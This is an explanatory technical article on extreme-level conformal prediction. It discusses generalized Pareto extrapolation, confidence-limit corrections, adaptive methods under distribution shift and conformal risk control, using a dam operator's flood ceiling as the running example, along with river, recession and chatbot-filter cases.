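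The operator usually has to estimate ξ as well, and the estimates tend to be too low in small samples. In simulations from *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020), maximum-likelihood estimates of ξ were biased downward with 60 or fewer excesses. The scale estimates were biased upward, which partly compensated, but extrapolation far into the tail still tended to underestimate extreme events. Bias from a threshold that is too low can worsen this underestimation or offset it.

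Belzile and Davison give an example of how badly extrapolation can fail. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan state of Vargas, causing landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. A model fitted to annual maxima up to 1998 implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

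For an exponential tail, Johnston averages the predicted distribution over the plausible values of its unknown parameter, using a standard Bayesian prior. This replaces the factor ln(1/p) with n(p^(−1/n) − 1), so that new observations exceed the limit with probability exactly p. With n = 50 excesses and p = 0.2%, the distance from the threshold to the limit rises from 6.2 to 6.6 times the average excess. The same correction is exact for a pure power law above a known threshold, after taking logarithms. But both tails have only one unknown parameter, while the GPD has two.

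### Replacing the estimate with a confidence limit

Pasche and colleagues use a more cautious correction, the upper end of a confidence interval for the score quantile. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the calibration data, that should contain the true quantile with a stated probability.

The operator splits the permitted miss probability between two sources of error. The first part, α₁, is for scores beyond the true quantile. The second part, α₂, is for calibration sets that lead the operator to underestimate that quantile. Let q be the true quantile of the scores at level 1−α₁, and let U be the upper end of a confidence interval for q at level 1−α₂. The proposition states that if the interval contains q with probability at least 1−α₂, and if

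(1−α₁)(1−α₂) ≥ 1−α,

then the limit Q(x) + U has marginal coverage of at least 1−α.

The proof multiplies two probabilities. Tomorrow's score is at most q with probability at least 1−α₁, by the definition of a quantile, and q is at most U with probability at least 1−α₂, by assumption. These events are independent because the first depends only on tomorrow's data and the second only on the calibration data, so both happen with probability at least (1−α₁)(1−α₂). Whenever they do, tomorrow's score is at most U and the flow is within the limit.

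For a 99.99% ceiling, α is 0.0001. The operator can split this equally, with α₁ = α₂ = 0.00005 (the Bonferroni correction). The product is then 0.99995² = 0.9999000025, just above the required 0.9999. The exact equal split is 1 − √0.9999, or about 0.0000500013 (the Šidák correction), but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Either way, the operator needs a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile of the scores.

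The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The proof ignores the lower end of the interval. If the interval is equally likely to miss on either side, q lies above U with probability α₂/2 instead of α₂, and the bound on the miss rate falls from 0.01% to 0.0075%. The proof also treats every underestimate of q as a certain miss, although the river would rarely exceed a ceiling that is only slightly too low. Finally, it doesn't account for the many calibration sets in which U is well above q.

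The exponential case shows how excessive this caution can be. With 50 excesses and an exact confidence interval, the limit lies about 13 times the average excess above the threshold, compared with 6.6 for Johnston's exact limit. If the ceiling were set at the higher limit, the river would exceed it less than one two-hundredth as often as the operator permits.

### Three ways to compute the limit

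Pasche and colleagues compare three kinds of confidence interval. The simplest uses the delta method, which estimates a standard error for the quantile and adds a multiple of it to the estimate. It is fast, but it treats errors in both directions as equally likely. This is unrealistic for an extreme quantile, because a small sample can rule out very low values much more easily than very high ones.

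Belzile and Davison conclude that nobody should use intervals of this kind for extreme risks. In their simulations with threshold excesses, the true value exceeded the upper limit around 30% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Computing the interval on a logarithmic scale lowered this only to 20–30%.

A profile-likelihood interval can be lopsided. For each candidate value of the quantile, the user finds the GPD with that quantile that maximizes the log-likelihood of the observed excesses. A 95% interval contains every candidate whose maximized log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum, and a 99.995% interval contains those within about 8.2.

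Belzile and Davison apply this method to 142 daily rainfall totals above 27 mm, recorded before the disaster at Maiquetía airport in Vargas. They estimate the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it.

At the levels the dam operator needs, the upper end can be much further away. In the example with a threshold of −60, a scale of 8 and ξ = 0.1, the estimated 99.995% quantile is 20. The table gives a rough upper end for this quantile's 99.995% interval, assuming the likelihood has its average shape for these estimates.

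| Calibration days | Excesses | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | about 140 |
| 3,163 | 158 | about 550 |
| 1,000 | 50 | more than 15,000 |

With 1,000 days, the ceiling is finite but too high to be useful. Fifty excesses are too few to rule out a tail index above 1 at this confidence level, and extrapolating such a tail gives an enormous quantile.

The third option, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the calibration scores with replacement and redoes the fit and the extrapolation each time. A high percentile of the resulting estimates is the upper limit. For a 99.995% interval this is the 99.9975th percentile, so the user needs about 40,000 repetitions to expect even one estimate above it. The R package ExtremeConformal defaults to 1,004 repetitions, according to its manual, R-universe's *Extreme Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2026). With so few, the upper limit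 is close to the largest estimate, and the bootstrap has the same shortage of extreme values that the method was meant to overcome.

### The simulation

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten inputs, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The first two inputs set the spread of the outcomes, which varied by a factor of about three. In the main experiments, the noise followed a Student t distribution, with a tail index between about 0.10 and 0.33 depending on the first input. Other experiments used Gaussian noise, which has a light tail.

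The researchers used calibration sets of 1,000, 3,163 and 10,000 points and miss probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻³·⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻⁵. Classical conformal prediction gives a finite limit in six of these 15 combinations. The threshold was always the 95% quantile of the scores, which left 50, 158 or 500 excesses. For each calibration size, they repeated the experiment 100 times and computed the average coverage.

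The heavy-tailed experiments used three base predictors:

- the true quantiles, for which the ideal correction is zero
- the EQRN neural network, trained on 5,000 observations
- a linear GPD model, which fits the strongly nonlinear data badly.

The Gaussian experiments used only the true quantiles.

The plain extrapolated quantile gave too little coverage with small calibration sets and at the highest confidence levels. Limits based on confidence intervals did much better, as the table shows.

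| Noise and base predictor | Profile likelihood | Bootstrap and delta method |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, true quantiles | Met the target in every setting | Slightly too low at the smallest α |
| Heavy-tailed, EQRN | Slightly too low at α = 10⁻⁵ with 10,000 points | Also too low in that setting |
| Heavy-tailed, linear model | Above the target in every setting | Above the target in every setting |
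| Gaussian, true quantiles | Above the target in every setting | Above the target in every setting |

The linear model's own predictions had very low coverage, so these results support the claim that the method can correct a bad model's average coverage. They don't show that the corrected limits suit each set of inputs. EQRN's uncorrected limits also had too little coverage, although the network predicts the quantiles accurately.

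All three kinds of interval consistently over-covered at the less extreme levels. The over-coverage was greater with Gaussian noise, probably in part because the intervals allow for tails much heavier than the true one. Pasche and colleagues name this excess caution as a drawback of the method. Their simulation results include coverage but not the height of the limits, so they do not show how much the caution raises the limits.

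The profile-likelihood method also had numerical problems. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 10⁻⁵, the search for the upper end of the interval failed in 85% of repetitions. The method must compute a 99.9995% interval for the 99.9995% quantile from only 50 excesses, so the likelihood is almost flat at high values of the quantile and the search may find no point where it drops far enough. The failure rate was at most 2% with 3,163 points and zero with 10,000. The delta method was also unstable with small calibration sets, at every confidence level, while the bootstrap always gave a finite limit.

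So the good coverage of the profile-likelihood method in its hardest setting rests on few successful repetitions. Even 100 successes would be a limited test of average coverage at these levels, because rare bad calibration sets can account for much of the miss rate. Suppose one set in 200 led to a ceiling that the river exceeded 1% of the time. Those sets would produce half the misses that a 99.99% ceiling allows, but there is a 61% chance that 100 repetitions would include none of them.

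Pasche and colleagues recommend the profile-likelihood limit. If the search fails, they suggest trying a slightly different threshold or another split between α₁ and α₂, and then using the bootstrap. By default, the R package tries the profile likelihood first and switches to the bootstrap if that is unstable. According to its manual, the plain extrapolated quantile is likely to give too little coverage. A companion package, described in *ExtremeCI R Package*, searches for the upper end without the user having to guess its range in advance.

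The search is most likely to fail when the data are consistent with very high quantiles, and the fallback then gives the operator the less cautious of the two limits.

### Does the confidence interval have the right coverage?

The proposition is correct, but it requires an interval that contains the true quantile with probability at least 1−α₂. The standard intervals achieve this coverage only approximately, and the approximation improves as the number of excesses grows.

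Belzile and Davison tested profile-likelihood intervals under favourable conditions, with data drawn from a GPD. They fitted the 20, 40 or 60 largest of 1,800 observations and extrapolated to the typical largest value among 9,000. The two-sided coverage was usually good, but the intervals tended to be too low. In the worst case, the true value was above the upper limit more than twice as often as it should have been.

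Because the proposition ignores the lower end of the interval, its proof still works if q lies above U with probability α₂ instead of the nominal α₂/2. But Belzile and Davison tested error rates of 0.5% to 5% on each side, while the operator needs 0.0025%. At that level, the true error rate could be many times the nominal one, and we couldn't detect this with any feasible number of past records.

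A refined likelihood method in the same study had very good coverage with more than about 50 excesses. With 60 excesses, its intervals were about 1.25 times as wide as the ordinary ones, and with 20 they were 1.75 to 2 times as wide. In *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, Wang and Xiao (2020) also advise against relying on ordinary large-sample intervals when the tail sample is small. For data whose largest values are missing, they switch to a small-sample method below 250 tail observations. Only the largest of the three calibration sizes in the simulation by Pasche and colleagues leaves that many excesses.

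A confidence interval with the wrong coverage can still give a good prediction limit. If U falls slightly below q in 1% of calibration sets, the proposition guarantees only about 99% coverage, but the actual miss rate hardly changes. This may explain why the delta method did fairly well in the simulation by Pasche and colleagues, despite its poor record for confidence intervals. The evidence for the method's coverage therefore comes more from simulations than from the proposition.

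### The assumption that replaces distribution-freeness

Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of classical conformal prediction. They call this an unavoidable trade-off because any finite limit at these levels needs some assumption about the distribution. They compare it to conditional coverage, where researchers also settle for guarantees that hold only as the sample grows.

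The new assumption is that the scores satisfy the domain-of-attraction condition, which the theorem behind the GPD requires. The theory also requires independent observations and a condition on how fast the approximation improves. Engelke and colleagues therefore describe the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions.

This assumption is mild, but it describes the limit as the threshold rises, and the operator has only 999 days of data. Suppose that a glacial lake bursts upstream on one day in 5,000, and the score on such days follows a power law that starts at a million. The scores still satisfy the assumption because their far tail is a power law. But with probability 82%, the 999 calibration days include no burst, and the GPD is then fitted only to ordinary days. As long as the resulting correction stays below a million, the river exceeds the ceiling on every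 burst day. Averaged over calibration samples, the miss rate is then at least 0.016%, above the 0.01% the operator permits.

A guarantee for 999 days would therefore need a stronger assumption, such as a limit on how far the tail may depart from a GPD above the threshold in use. The operator cannot confirm from the data that this assumption holds. Wang and Xiao cite a proof that no procedure can consistently determine whether a given number of excesses is appropriate. Their example mixes a normal distribution (probability 0.8) with a Pareto distribution (probability 0.2). In this mixture, only the few largest observations reflect the true tail, so using many excesses brings in misleading ones, and using few makes the usual intervals unreliable.

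More data don't solve the problem if the threshold stays at the 95% quantile. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory* (2024) shows that if a confidence limit converges to a value even slightly different from the true quantile, its coverage of that quantile tends to 0 or 1 as the sample grows, depending on the direction of the error. The interval narrows around the wrong value. This could explain why the profile-likelihood limit fell short in the simulation with the largest calibration set but not in those with smaller ones. The paper adds that such a limit may still be accurate in practice, since the bias can be small. Even so, the operator should raise the threshold as the record grows.

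The choice of score can also leave the relevant tail out of the fit. Suppose 799 of the calibration days are dry and 200 fall in the snowmelt season, with true 99.99% quantiles of 46 and 1,066, as in the earlier example. If the model predicts these quantiles correctly, a dry day with no flow scores −46, and a snowmelt day scores higher only if its flow exceeds 1,020. The 50 highest scores will therefore almost always come from dry days, and the GPD fitted to them will describe the errors on those days rather than in the snowmelt season.

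Now suppose the model predicts only 533 for snowmelt days. Without a correction, the river would exceed the ceiling about six times as often as allowed, and the right correction would be about 220. But in nearly half of calibration sets of this size, the 50 highest scores would still include no snowmelt days, and the plain extrapolation would give a correction close to zero. The upper confidence limit might be high enough, but only because 50 excesses leave the tail so uncertain. Using that limit would also raise the ceiling on dry days by the same amount.

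Dividing each score by that day's predicted scale would make the scores from the two seasons more comparable. The proposition would still apply, because it holds for any score.

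## When extreme events cluster or the data change

Every guarantee so far assumes that tomorrow's data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. This assumption often fails on a real river. Snowmelt makes the forecast errors larger in June than in January, so a correction that is right on average over the year is too small in June. If a warmer climate or a new reservoir upstream causes a lasting change in the errors, the old scores no longer represent them, and coverage can be wrong even when averaged over the whole year.

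Clustering is harder to notice because it can leave the long-run distribution of the errors unchanged. Suppose the errors come in five-day spells, with the same score on each day of a spell. The operator's 999 days then contain only about 200 different scores. If the operator still uses the largest score to set a 99.9% ceiling, the flow on a day several years later will exceed that ceiling with probability 1/201, or about 0.5%, five times the permitted 0.1%. A good forecast removes some of the clustering, since the model already uses yesterday's water level.

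### Weighting the calibration days

The operator can give more weight to calibration days that more closely resemble tomorrow. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) derives the weights for when the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome for given inputs stays the same. Each calibration day's weight is the likelihood ratio of its inputs, which is how many times as common that weather is under the new conditions as under the old ones. The operator sorts the scores as before, treats tomorrow's score as infinite, and picks the smallest score with at least 1−α of the total weight at or below it. If the weights are correct, the limit has marginal coverage of at least 1−α under the new conditions.

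For example, suppose 200 of the 999 calibration days fall in the snowmelt season, and that season is about to become twice as long. Each snowmelt day gets a weight of 2 and each dry day a weight of 0.75, which keeps the total at about 999. The ceiling is finite only if α is at least tomorrow's share of the total weight, where the total includes tomorrow's weight. That share is 0.075% on a dry day and 0.2% on a snowmelt day. A 99.9% ceiling (α = 0.1%) is therefore infinite for the whole snowmelt season, although it would be finite without the weights.

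The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a shift by sampling the test cases unevenly. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighting by the true likelihood ratio raised this to 90.8%. The true ratio is unknown in practice, but a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate it, and the estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. One of the two classifiers sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to a case being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities.

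Weighting also made coverage vary more from split to split. Tibshirani and colleagues attribute this to a smaller effective sample size, which they estimate as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When they ran the unweighted method with only that many calibration points, its coverage varied by almost the same amount.

Likelihood ratios of the inputs don't help when the river itself changes, so that the same rain produces more water than it used to. For this case, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proposes weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, with a weight of 1 for tomorrow. If the change is gradual, data from k days ago might get the weight ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, a day one week ago gets a weight of 0.93 and a day one year ago gets 0.03.

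The paper applies these weights to 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. At a 90% target, ordinary full conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the readings, mostly because the transfers became noisier in the middle of the period. The weighted version covered 89.0%. Also weighting recent data more heavily in the forecasting model raised coverage to 89.3%, with intervals 7% narrower than the ordinary method's. After the researchers shuffled the readings into random order, every version covered about 90%.

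### What forgetting costs at extreme levels

With ρ = 0.99, the past days have a total weight below 99, however long the record is. Tomorrow's share of the weight is therefore always above 1%, so even a 99% ceiling is infinite. The formula for the effective sample size gives about 199 here, which is too optimistic. With ρ = 0.999, the operator's 999 days have a total weight of about 631, and the smallest α that gives a finite ceiling rises from 0.1% to 0.16%.

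The operator would like to forget old days quickly, because they may mislead, but needs to remember them to get a finite ceiling. The coverage bound in the paper shows how severe this conflict is. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the days are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per day in this measure, the weights ρ^k add at most

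2ε/(1−ρ)

to the miss probability. A finite ceiling requires 1−ρ to be smaller than α, so the bound is then larger than 2ε/α. To keep the added miss probability below α itself, ε has to be less than α²/2. For a 99.9% ceiling, that allows a change of one in two million per day, or less than 0.02 percentage points per year.

After a sudden change, the added probability of a miss is at most ρ^k, where k is the number of days since the change. With ρ = 0.999, this bound takes 19 years to fall below 0.1%.

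Both are worst-case bounds, and the real loss may be much smaller, but the operator cannot show this from a record with one or two relevant days. According to the paper, an added error of this kind can also greatly increase the total when α is extremely low.

### Adjusting the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs no advance knowledge of how the data will change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working level α_t, which the user updates after each outcome:

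α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed on day t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which they set to 0.005. A miss lowers the working level, which raises the next ceiling. Each day without a miss lowers the ceiling a little.

Gibbs and Candès used adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to predict the daily volatility of share prices with a target coverage of 90%. Over two-year windows, ACI's coverage varied no more than chance alone would produce. Coverage with a fixed level strayed far from 90%, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They show results for four of the twelve shares they examined, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed, but report that ACI did well on all twelve.

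The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data. Once the working level falls below zero, the ceiling is infinite, so no further miss can lower it. Once it rises above 1, the interval is empty and every day is a miss, which brings it down again. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ. Its total change over T days is γ times the sum of the daily differences α − err_t, so this sum cannot grow without limit. Dividing by T shows that the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

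(max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data. An operator could satisfy it at 99.99% by announcing an infinite ceiling on 9,999 days and a ceiling of zero on the 10,000th.

ACI comes uncomfortably close to doing this at extreme levels. Suppose α = 0.001, γ = 0.005 and the working level starts at α. One miss changes it to

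0.001 + 0.005 × (0.001 − 1) = −0.003995.

Each later day without a miss raises the level by only 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005. The level therefore stays negative for 799 days, and the ceiling is infinite throughout. With only 999 calibration scores, the ceiling stays infinite until the level is back at 0.001, so the operator has no finite ceiling for 999 days, or 2.7 years, after a flood that exceeded the previous ceiling.

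The table shows the effect of a single miss at several confidence levels. It assumes γ = 0.005 and enough calibration scores that every positive level gives a finite ceiling. The last column is the time until the long-run bound falls to α, at which point the bound limits the miss rate to twice the target.

| Confidence level | Working level after one miss | Time with an infinite ceiling | Time until the bound falls to α |
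|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.55% | none | 5 years |
| 99% | 0.505% | none | 54 years |
| 99.9% | −0.3995% | 799 days | 550 years |
| 99.99% | −0.48995% | 9,799 days | 5,500 years |

The average miss rate hides this problem. If the days are independent and every positive level gives an accurate ceiling, at 99.9% the ceiling is infinite on about 45% of days in the long run. On the other days, the river has about a 0.18% chance of exceeding the ceiling, nearly twice the target. The infinite ceilings bring the overall rate down to 0.1%.

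At 99.9%, a step size of 0.001 would keep the working level from falling below zero after one miss, but the long-run bound would take about 2,700 years to reach α. Cuonzo and Deliu describe two extensions, AgACI and DtACI, that run several step sizes in parallel and combine the results, so the user doesn't have to choose one. At extreme levels, though, large steps still produce infinite ceilings and small ones adapt very slowly.

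Infinite intervals also occur at ordinary coverage levels. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) reports that ACI often produces them. To compare interval lengths, the paper either replaces each infinite length with twice the largest error or uses the median length. In *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ACI at the 90% level on share prices, electricity demand, temperatures in Delhi and simulated data. The average interval width was infinite on every data set.

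### Tracking the score threshold directly

Newer online methods avoid infinite intervals by updating the correction itself instead of a probability level. The simplest version, which *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) calls quantile tracking, uses the rule

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where q_t is the correction and η is a step size in the units of the score, here cubic metres per second. The correction rises by η(1−α) after a miss and falls by ηα after every other day. It never involves a quantile of past scores, so it is always finite. The full method adds a term for misses that have accumulated over time and a forecast of the next score.

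Wu and colleagues tested quantile tracking and ACI on Amazon's share price, using a simple autoregressive model. Both methods covered about 90% of outcomes. Quantile tracking's intervals had an average width of 19.1 and a median width of 15.0. ACI's median width was smaller, at 13.8, but its average width was infinite.

Even a finite ceiling can stay too high or too low for a long time. At 99.99% with η = 50, the correction falls by 0.005 a day, or less than 2 cubic metres per second a year. A ceiling that starts 100 cubic metres per second too high therefore takes about 55 years to come down. If it starts 200 too low, about four floods must exceed it before it is high enough. Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, criticize earlier online methods for shrinking the interval until it misses and only then expanding it. At a 90%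 target, misses are frequent and each one prompts a correction, but a dam operator cannot safely rely on floods to correct the ceiling.

The long-run guarantee also changes. Over T days, the correction changes by η times the sum of err_t − α, so the miss rate is close to α only if the correction stays within a limited range. Wu and colleagues note that work on online methods generally assumes bounded scores for this reason. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). With B = 1,000 and η = 50, this bound takes about 575 years to fall to 0.01%. The bound doesn't apply to a heavy tail with no upper limit, because no such B exists.

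Several methods use more information from each day than whether the interval missed. Wu and colleagues add a term that depends on how far the score was from the threshold. The term grows with this distance at first, then fades, so that one outlier does not distort later intervals. For a fixed step size η, they prove that any N consecutive steps contain at most one miss, where N is 1/α rounded down. This guarantee is much stronger than one about the long-run average, but the proof requires η to exceed 2NB. With α = 0.001 and B = 1,000, a single miss would raise the ceiling on the river's flow by about two million cubic metres per second.

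Du and colleagues also use the ordinary quantile of recent scores, which dampens overreactions to a single day. Their long-run bound contains a bias that does not shrink with time. They describe it as a worst case and show how to reduce it, but even a bias of a tenth of a percentage point would be ten times a target of 0.01%. The quantile of recent scores also helps little at that level because recent scores, like any small calibration set, include too few large errors.

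*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several tracking rules and scales their steps to the range of recent scores. After a few years without a flood, the recent scores span a narrow range, so the steps are small when the next flood comes.

### Seasonal weights on the Aare

Extreme conformal prediction, which extrapolates the scores with a GPD, can also use weights. Pasche and colleagues did this for the river Aare at Bern, where floods have caused some of the costliest damage in Switzerland. Their models forecast extreme quantiles of the next day's flow from the previous ten days of rainfall at six sites and flow at an upstream gauge. They trained the models on data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for calibration, and tested the limits on the 38 years up to 1999.

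The Aare carries more water in late spring and summer, and its extreme flows are then larger and more frequent. Pasche and colleagues divided the year into 24 blocks of 15 or 16 days and fitted a separate correction for each. For block b, a calibration day in block B gets the weight

w = 1 + cos(2π(B − b)/24).

The weight is 2 for days in the same block, 1 for days three months away and 0 for days half a year away. The weighted GPD fit multiplies each excess's contribution to the log-likelihood by its weight, so it chooses the scale σ and tail index ξ that maximize the sum of

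w × [−log σ − (1/ξ + 1) log(1 + ξz/σ)]

over the excesses z. The remaining steps, including the cautious upper confidence limit, are the same as in the unweighted method.

These weights account for seasonal changes but not for clustering. Pasche and colleagues argue that the dependence left in the scores is probably weak and short-lived, and should not affect average coverage much.

The tests used five base models, from a neural network to a constant quantile that does not depend on the weather. The uncorrected predictions mostly gave too little coverage. Classical conformal prediction with the same seasonal weights worked at the lowest confidence levels, but gave worse coverage than no correction at some moderately high ones. The extreme method met the target coverage with every base model at every level above 95%.

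At 99.9%, a correct limit would have about 14 misses in the 38 years. The extreme limits were not much higher than the classical ones, and in some seasonal blocks they were lower. At 99.99%, the classical limit was infinite, while the extreme limit was finite and, in the researchers' judgement, not too large compared with the usual variation in flow. In the year they show in detail, the flow exceeded the neural network's 99.99% prediction once, on 25 July 1973, and the corrected limit covered that day. Only 1.4 misses were expected at this level, so meeting the target is weak evidence that the limit is correct.

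With weights, the classical method needs a longer calibration period than the 999 days that are otherwise enough for a finite 99.9% limit. In a test of calibration periods from 3 to 15 years, the weighted limit was infinite for periods of up to five years. A calibration day has, on average, half the weight of a day in the same block as the test day, so five years of data count as only about 913 days.

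The extreme method gave finite limits for every calibration length and met the target coverage in almost all cases. Where it fell short, it came closer than the classical limits or the uncorrected predictions. At some of the lower confidence levels, coverage fell as the calibration period grew. Pasche and colleagues suggest this happened because the largest flows came in years 1, 3 and 15, so the years in between mostly added ordinary days. The result can therefore depend on a few floods even with a decade of data.

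The test also left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour changed markedly from then on. Seasonal weights would not have corrected for this change, since they give a June day in 1955 the same weight when predicting June 2005 as when predicting June 1995. Pasche and colleagues say that long-term dependence, or a change in how the flow responds to the weather, may require other methods.

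### A recession study with too little coverage

*Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026) forecast the probability of a US recession up to six months ahead, using a test period that differed sharply from the calibration data. The training data contained 635 months up to the end of 2019. The 65 test months began in January 2020, so they included the COVID-19 recession and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023.

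The intervals came from ACI with a 90% coverage target and a calibration set of the 254 most recent training months. They covered only 67.8% of outcomes six months ahead. The 90% quantile of the errors was 3.0 percentage points in the calibration set and 27.1 in the test period.

Aadithiyan then chose the 254 calibration months with the most extreme errors, both small and large, to make the range of scores as wide as possible. Coverage rose to 81.4%, or 48 of 59 months compared with 40 before, so the improvement comes from eight months. The intervals also tripled in width, from 10.6 to 32.6 percentage points.

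The evidence for choosing a varied calibration set came from 200 random sets of the same size. The spread of their scores explained 85% of the variation in six-month coverage, while the number of recession months explained 2%. Aadithiyan cautions that the 200 sets overlap and share one test period. The same ranking held in data from the euro area and four other countries, though the relationship was weaker.

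Much of the gain may come from indirectly raising the confidence level. If half of the chosen months come from each end of the ranking, the 90% quantile of their scores is roughly the 96% quantile of the scores for all 635 months. Selecting calibration cases by their scores also invalidates the rank argument, so the wider intervals have no conformal guarantee.

Aadithiyan also tried three standard repairs, but none raised coverage to the target level. Group-wise calibration reduced it to 61.0%, even when the method was given the correct recession months. Only two test months fell in a recession, and the intervals for the other 63 were calibrated without the large errors from past recessions. The other two repairs were conformal PID control, which tracks the score threshold directly, and a GPD fitted to the scores above their 80% quantile.

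The GPD result does not test extrapolation to extreme levels, because the target was α = 10% and ordinary conformal prediction with 254 scores gives finite intervals down to α = 0.4%. About 25 calibration scores lay above the required quantile, so a GPD was unlikely to give a very different answer from the ranked scores. The intervals failed because errors were much larger in the test period than in the calibration set. The same problem would arise at extreme levels, since a GPD fitted to old errors extrapolates their tail.

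Even the size of the original shortfall is uncertain. The main results were based on errors on months the model had trained on, which tend to be too small. When Aadithiyan used errors on months the model had not yet seen, the six-month coverage was 84.7% with the recent months and 96.6% with the varied ones. With so few test months, neither figure differs clearly from 90%.

Aadithiyan also applied the calibration methods to a simpler recession model. All of them gave coverage close to or above 97%, but the intervals were 40 to 335 times as wide as the range of the actual outcomes.

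## Limiting how large the losses are when the interval fails

Suppose the dam operator compares two ceilings over the same 20 days, and the river exceeds each on two days. It exceeds the first by 4 and 6 cubic metres per second, which the spillway can handle. It exceeds the second by 40 and 360, which floods the town downstream. Both ceilings have a miss rate of 10%, so they are equally good if judged only by coverage.

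The operator has to measure the size of the misses to tell them apart. Each day's loss is the amount by which the flow exceeds the ceiling, or zero if it doesn't. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss, so losses stay at or below the 90% VaR with probability 90%. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, so the 90% CVaR is the average over the worst 10%.

| Measure | How to find it from 20 losses | First ceiling | Second ceiling |
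|---|---|---|---|
| 90% VaR | 18th smallest | 0 | 0 |
| 90% CVaR | average of the two largest | 5 | 200 |
| 95% VaR | 19th smallest | 4 | 40 |
| 95% CVaR | the largest | 6 | 360 |

If the worst flood had exceeded the second ceiling by 3,600 instead of 360, neither VaR would change, but the 95% CVaR would be ten times as high.

CVaR is harder to control than an ordinary average, because changing one loss can change which cases count as the worst. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 gets around this. Let p be the tail fraction, such as 10%. For any number c, the CVaR is at most the average of

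c + max{loss − c, 0}/p,

and the best choice of c makes the two equal. For the second ceiling, c = 40 gives 40 + 10 × 320/20 = 200, the correct value, and c = 100 gives 230.

### Controlling the average loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from controlling the chance of a miss to controlling the average loss. The user chooses a setting of the system instead of the width of an interval.

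Take a chatbot with a filter that withholds any reply whose automatic toxicity score is above a threshold. The loss is the harm done by the reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is zero if the filter withholds it. The developers have 999 calibration replies with known harm and want an average loss of at most r = 0.05 on new ones. They choose the highest threshold at which

(total calibration loss + B)/(n_c+1) ≤ r,

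where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The total calibration loss may therefore be at most 1,000 × 0.05 − 1 = 49.

To see why this works, suppose the developers also knew the harm of the new reply. They could then pick the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 replies is at most 0.05. That threshold does not depend on which reply is new, and under exchangeability the new reply is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Its expected loss at that threshold is therefore the average, which is at most 0.05.

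The developers don't know the new loss, so the rule replaces it with B. This can only make the total too high, so the threshold they choose is the same or lower. The last step needs monotone losses, meaning that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. The lower threshold then keeps the expected loss within the limit. (The safest setting must also meet the target, which it does here because a filter can withhold everything.)

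If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes split conformal prediction. It also has the same kind of floor, B/(n_c+1). When r is below this floor, the developers have to use the safest setting even if the calibration set has no losses.

The guarantee can fail completely if the losses are not monotone. Suppose the developers choose among a huge number of differently worded instructions for the chatbot, each of which randomly leads to harm in most conversations. With enough instructions, one will happen to cause no harm in any of the 999 calibration conversations. The rule could select it, although it is as harmful as the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B in such cases. One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at any setting at least as cautious, but this is useful only if the losses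 are already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. Monotone losses make the choice of setting stable when one case is left out, and this stability controls the risk.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model left unmarked, and the target was 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

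With small calibration sets, the rule can be too cautious. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate how much of the permitted loss the rule leaves unused and redistribute it without weakening the guarantee. In an image-classification task with 50 calibration images and a target loss of 15%, their method raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and made the prediction sets 17.2% smaller.

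A limit on the average loss still allows rare but severe losses. An average loss of 0.001 could mean a tiny harm in every conversation or the worst possible harm in one conversation in 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how to control a quantile of the loss, but left controlling CVaR as an open problem.

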